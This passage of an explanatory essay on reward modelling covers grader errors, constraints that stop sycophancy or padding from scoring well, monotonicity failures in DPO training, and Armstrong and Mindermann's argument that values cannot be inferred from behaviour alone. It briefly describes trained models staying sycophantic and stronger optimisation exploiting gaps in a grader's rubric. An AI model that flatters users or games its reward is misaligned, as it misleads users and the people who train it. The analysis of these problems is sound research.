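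Even when one response does dominate another, the grader may not detect it. Mu and colleagues' largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly on average, and their smallest only 43.8%. The reward for brief refusals used 15 such statements. If errors were independent, even the largest grader would judge all 15 correctly for only about 37% of responses. A hard constraint applies to the grader's scores, so the reward can still rank a worse response higher if the grader misjudged it. Gaebler and colleagues found that some sycophancy remained however large they made the penalty, partly because the grader had given some sycophantic responses low sycophancy scores.

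Some qualities of a response aren't visible in its text. Sincere and sycophantic praise for a poem, for example, can use the same words. The grader in Gaebler and colleagues' system therefore requests a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the verdict changes. So a description of the outcome has to include what the model would have written in a different situation.

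Many qualities also help only up to a point. Polite phrases eventually become grovelling, and a longer answer is better only until it has covered what the reader needs. No monotone function of length can represent this. Gaebler and colleagues split such a quality in two, giving feedback one score for being too harsh and another for being too soft. Length can be split in the same way. If the ideal answer to a question has 200 words, a 100-word answer is faulted for omission and a 400-word answer for padding. Both faults can have negative weights, and neither answer dominates the other.

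This makes the constraint hold by making the grader's job harder. The grader must now judge whether a question needs 20, 200 or 2,000 words. If the grader is a language model, its judgments of the right length may differ from users', and the weights can't correct that. Kitch and Shah's method, which they also used to compare human and language-model evaluators, is one way to look for such differences.

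Errors in a reward model matter more than errors in an adviser's utility function. An adviser chooses from a fixed list of flights or treatments, but training can search through an enormous number of possible responses for high-scoring ones. If the reward model gives polite phrases a positive weight, adding another always raises the score. Gaebler and colleagues only selected the best of a few ready-made responses, and they acknowledge that stronger optimisation might exploit gaps in the rubric.

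### When the preferred response loses points

Research on AI training also uses "monotonicity" for a property of the learning process. When a model learns that someone prefers a to b, one would expect its score for a to rise and its score for b to fall. This property concerns how scores respond to new data, whereas a background constraint concerns how the scores of different outcomes compare at any one time.

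In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) show that the expectation often fails. They trained six versions of Meta's Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable the model makes it than a reference model does. They recorded the scores of the preferred and rejected responses before and after each training step. Either score could rise or fall, so a model could become less likely to produce a response immediately after a training step in which that response was the preferred one.

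Training a reward model on a preference for response a over response b can lower the score of a, because both scores depend on the same parameters. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a linear model in which a has a value of 1 on some feature and b has a value of 2. Fitting the preference for a reduces the weight on that feature, which lowers both scores.

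Bareilles and colleagues prove a weaker property. If a model is at a well-defined minimum of its training loss and receives a new comparison favoring a over b, with a very small weight, the score of a rises relative to the score of b. This holds for DPO and many related methods. To guarantee that the score of a itself rises, they need a condition on a table with a row and a column for every possible response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so they consider this guarantee highly unlikely for language models.

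A learner can have either kind of monotonicity without the other. Suppose a reward model adds up scores for detail and clarity, and both start with a weight of 1. Someone prefers a, which has less detail than b but is clearer. A small training step moves the weights in proportion to the differences between a and b, which are −2 for detail and +1 for clarity:

| | Detail | Clarity | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.8 and 1.1 |
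|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (preferred) | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The reward satisfies the background constraint before and after the step, because both weights are positive and more detail or clarity never lowers the score. The lead of b over a shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, as expected from Bareilles and colleagues' theorem. But the score of a falls, leaving a 0.6 behind c, an option that nobody had mentioned and that was previously tied with a.

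A learner that keeps a separate score for every response can violate dominance. For example, if response p is more detailed than q and just as clear, but a careless annotator prefers q, the learner might raise q's score from 0 to 0.1 and lower p's from 0 to −0.1. Both scores move as expected, but p now scores lower than q.

Fageot and colleagues prove that learners that score each item separately always respond in the expected direction, but give a score of zero to any item that nobody has compared. The researchers also find a class of linear models that keeps this guarantee and can generalise. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score for the video itself. In simulations with 20 items, adding such category information greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. This was a favourable test, because the simulated preferences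 had the same structure as the model.

The failure can also affect comparisons that come from a written policy. Teaching a model that a polite refusal is better than a rude one could lower the scores of both, and some third response might then score highest. It is therefore safer to compare an ideal response with several kinds of bad response, as Mu and colleagues did.

### Values and errors

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better response more often than the worse one, but no choice data can confirm this. If 73% of annotators choose a over b, a may be better by one point and people usually choose well, but the formula fits equally well if a is worse by one point and people usually choose badly.

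Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this problem general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with

p(R) = π.

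For any R, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores R and always produces π. More observations don't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an AI system can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

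This is worse than the ambiguity that researchers usually worry about. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, and that a common remedy is to add a criterion for choosing among them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, the natural criterion, favours the wrong explanations. A program that reproduces someone's behaviour needs only another line or two to say that the person values doing exactly that. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The difference in length is a conjecture rather than a theorem, and the whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming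 language. But reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same length as the realistic one, so simplicity doesn't even distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or their planning, which it can't get from observation. A background constraint is an assumption about values. Suppose that a learner knows that some outcomes dominate others. This rules out some of the strange explanations but not all of them:

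| What the person values | How the person plans | Does a dominance constraint rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of their real values | Always aims for the worst result | Yes |
| Nothing | Behaves the same way whatever they value | Only if the constraint is strict |
| Whatever they happen to do | Perfectly | Only if they sometimes choose a dominated option |

The constraint is most useful against the first of these. If the learner also assumes that people plan in the same way for every choice, one comparison with a known answer is enough to show whether they tend to choose the better option or the worse one. Researchers use the same reasoning when they include a dominated option in a survey to estimate how many people are guessing. But a constraint on outcomes can't rule out the possibility that people choose well when the answer is obvious and badly when it isn't.

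Knowing what a person prefers, other things being equal, also cannot settle trade-offs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two explanations give her opposite preferences about who wins this hand. Suppose the learner knows that Alice likes having more money and likes Bob to be happy, other things being equal. If she wins, she has more money but Bob is less happy, so neither outcome is better on both counts, and the learner cannot rule out either explanation.

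A sign constraint also cannot correct a reward model when a weight has the right sign but the wrong size. Suppose that one extra point of accuracy is worth 1 and one extra point of confident tone is worth 0.5, but annotators choose as if confident tone were worth 1.5. Both weights are positive, so a sign constraint changes neither, and the reward model will prefer an answer that is one point more confident to one that is one point more accurate. Sycophancy was easier to deal with only because the developers had decided that it should never count in a response's favour.

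That was a decision about what to treat as an error, and they could not have made it from the choice data alone. The same is true when a woman prefers the birth that a constraint ranks lower. Neither a hard nor a soft constraint can show whether her answer is a mistake or an unusual preference.

Assumptions about planning can sometimes do better. In the Chinese health survey, the differences in answers between interviewers are good evidence of mistakes only because we assume that what people want for their own health doesn't depend on who is asking.
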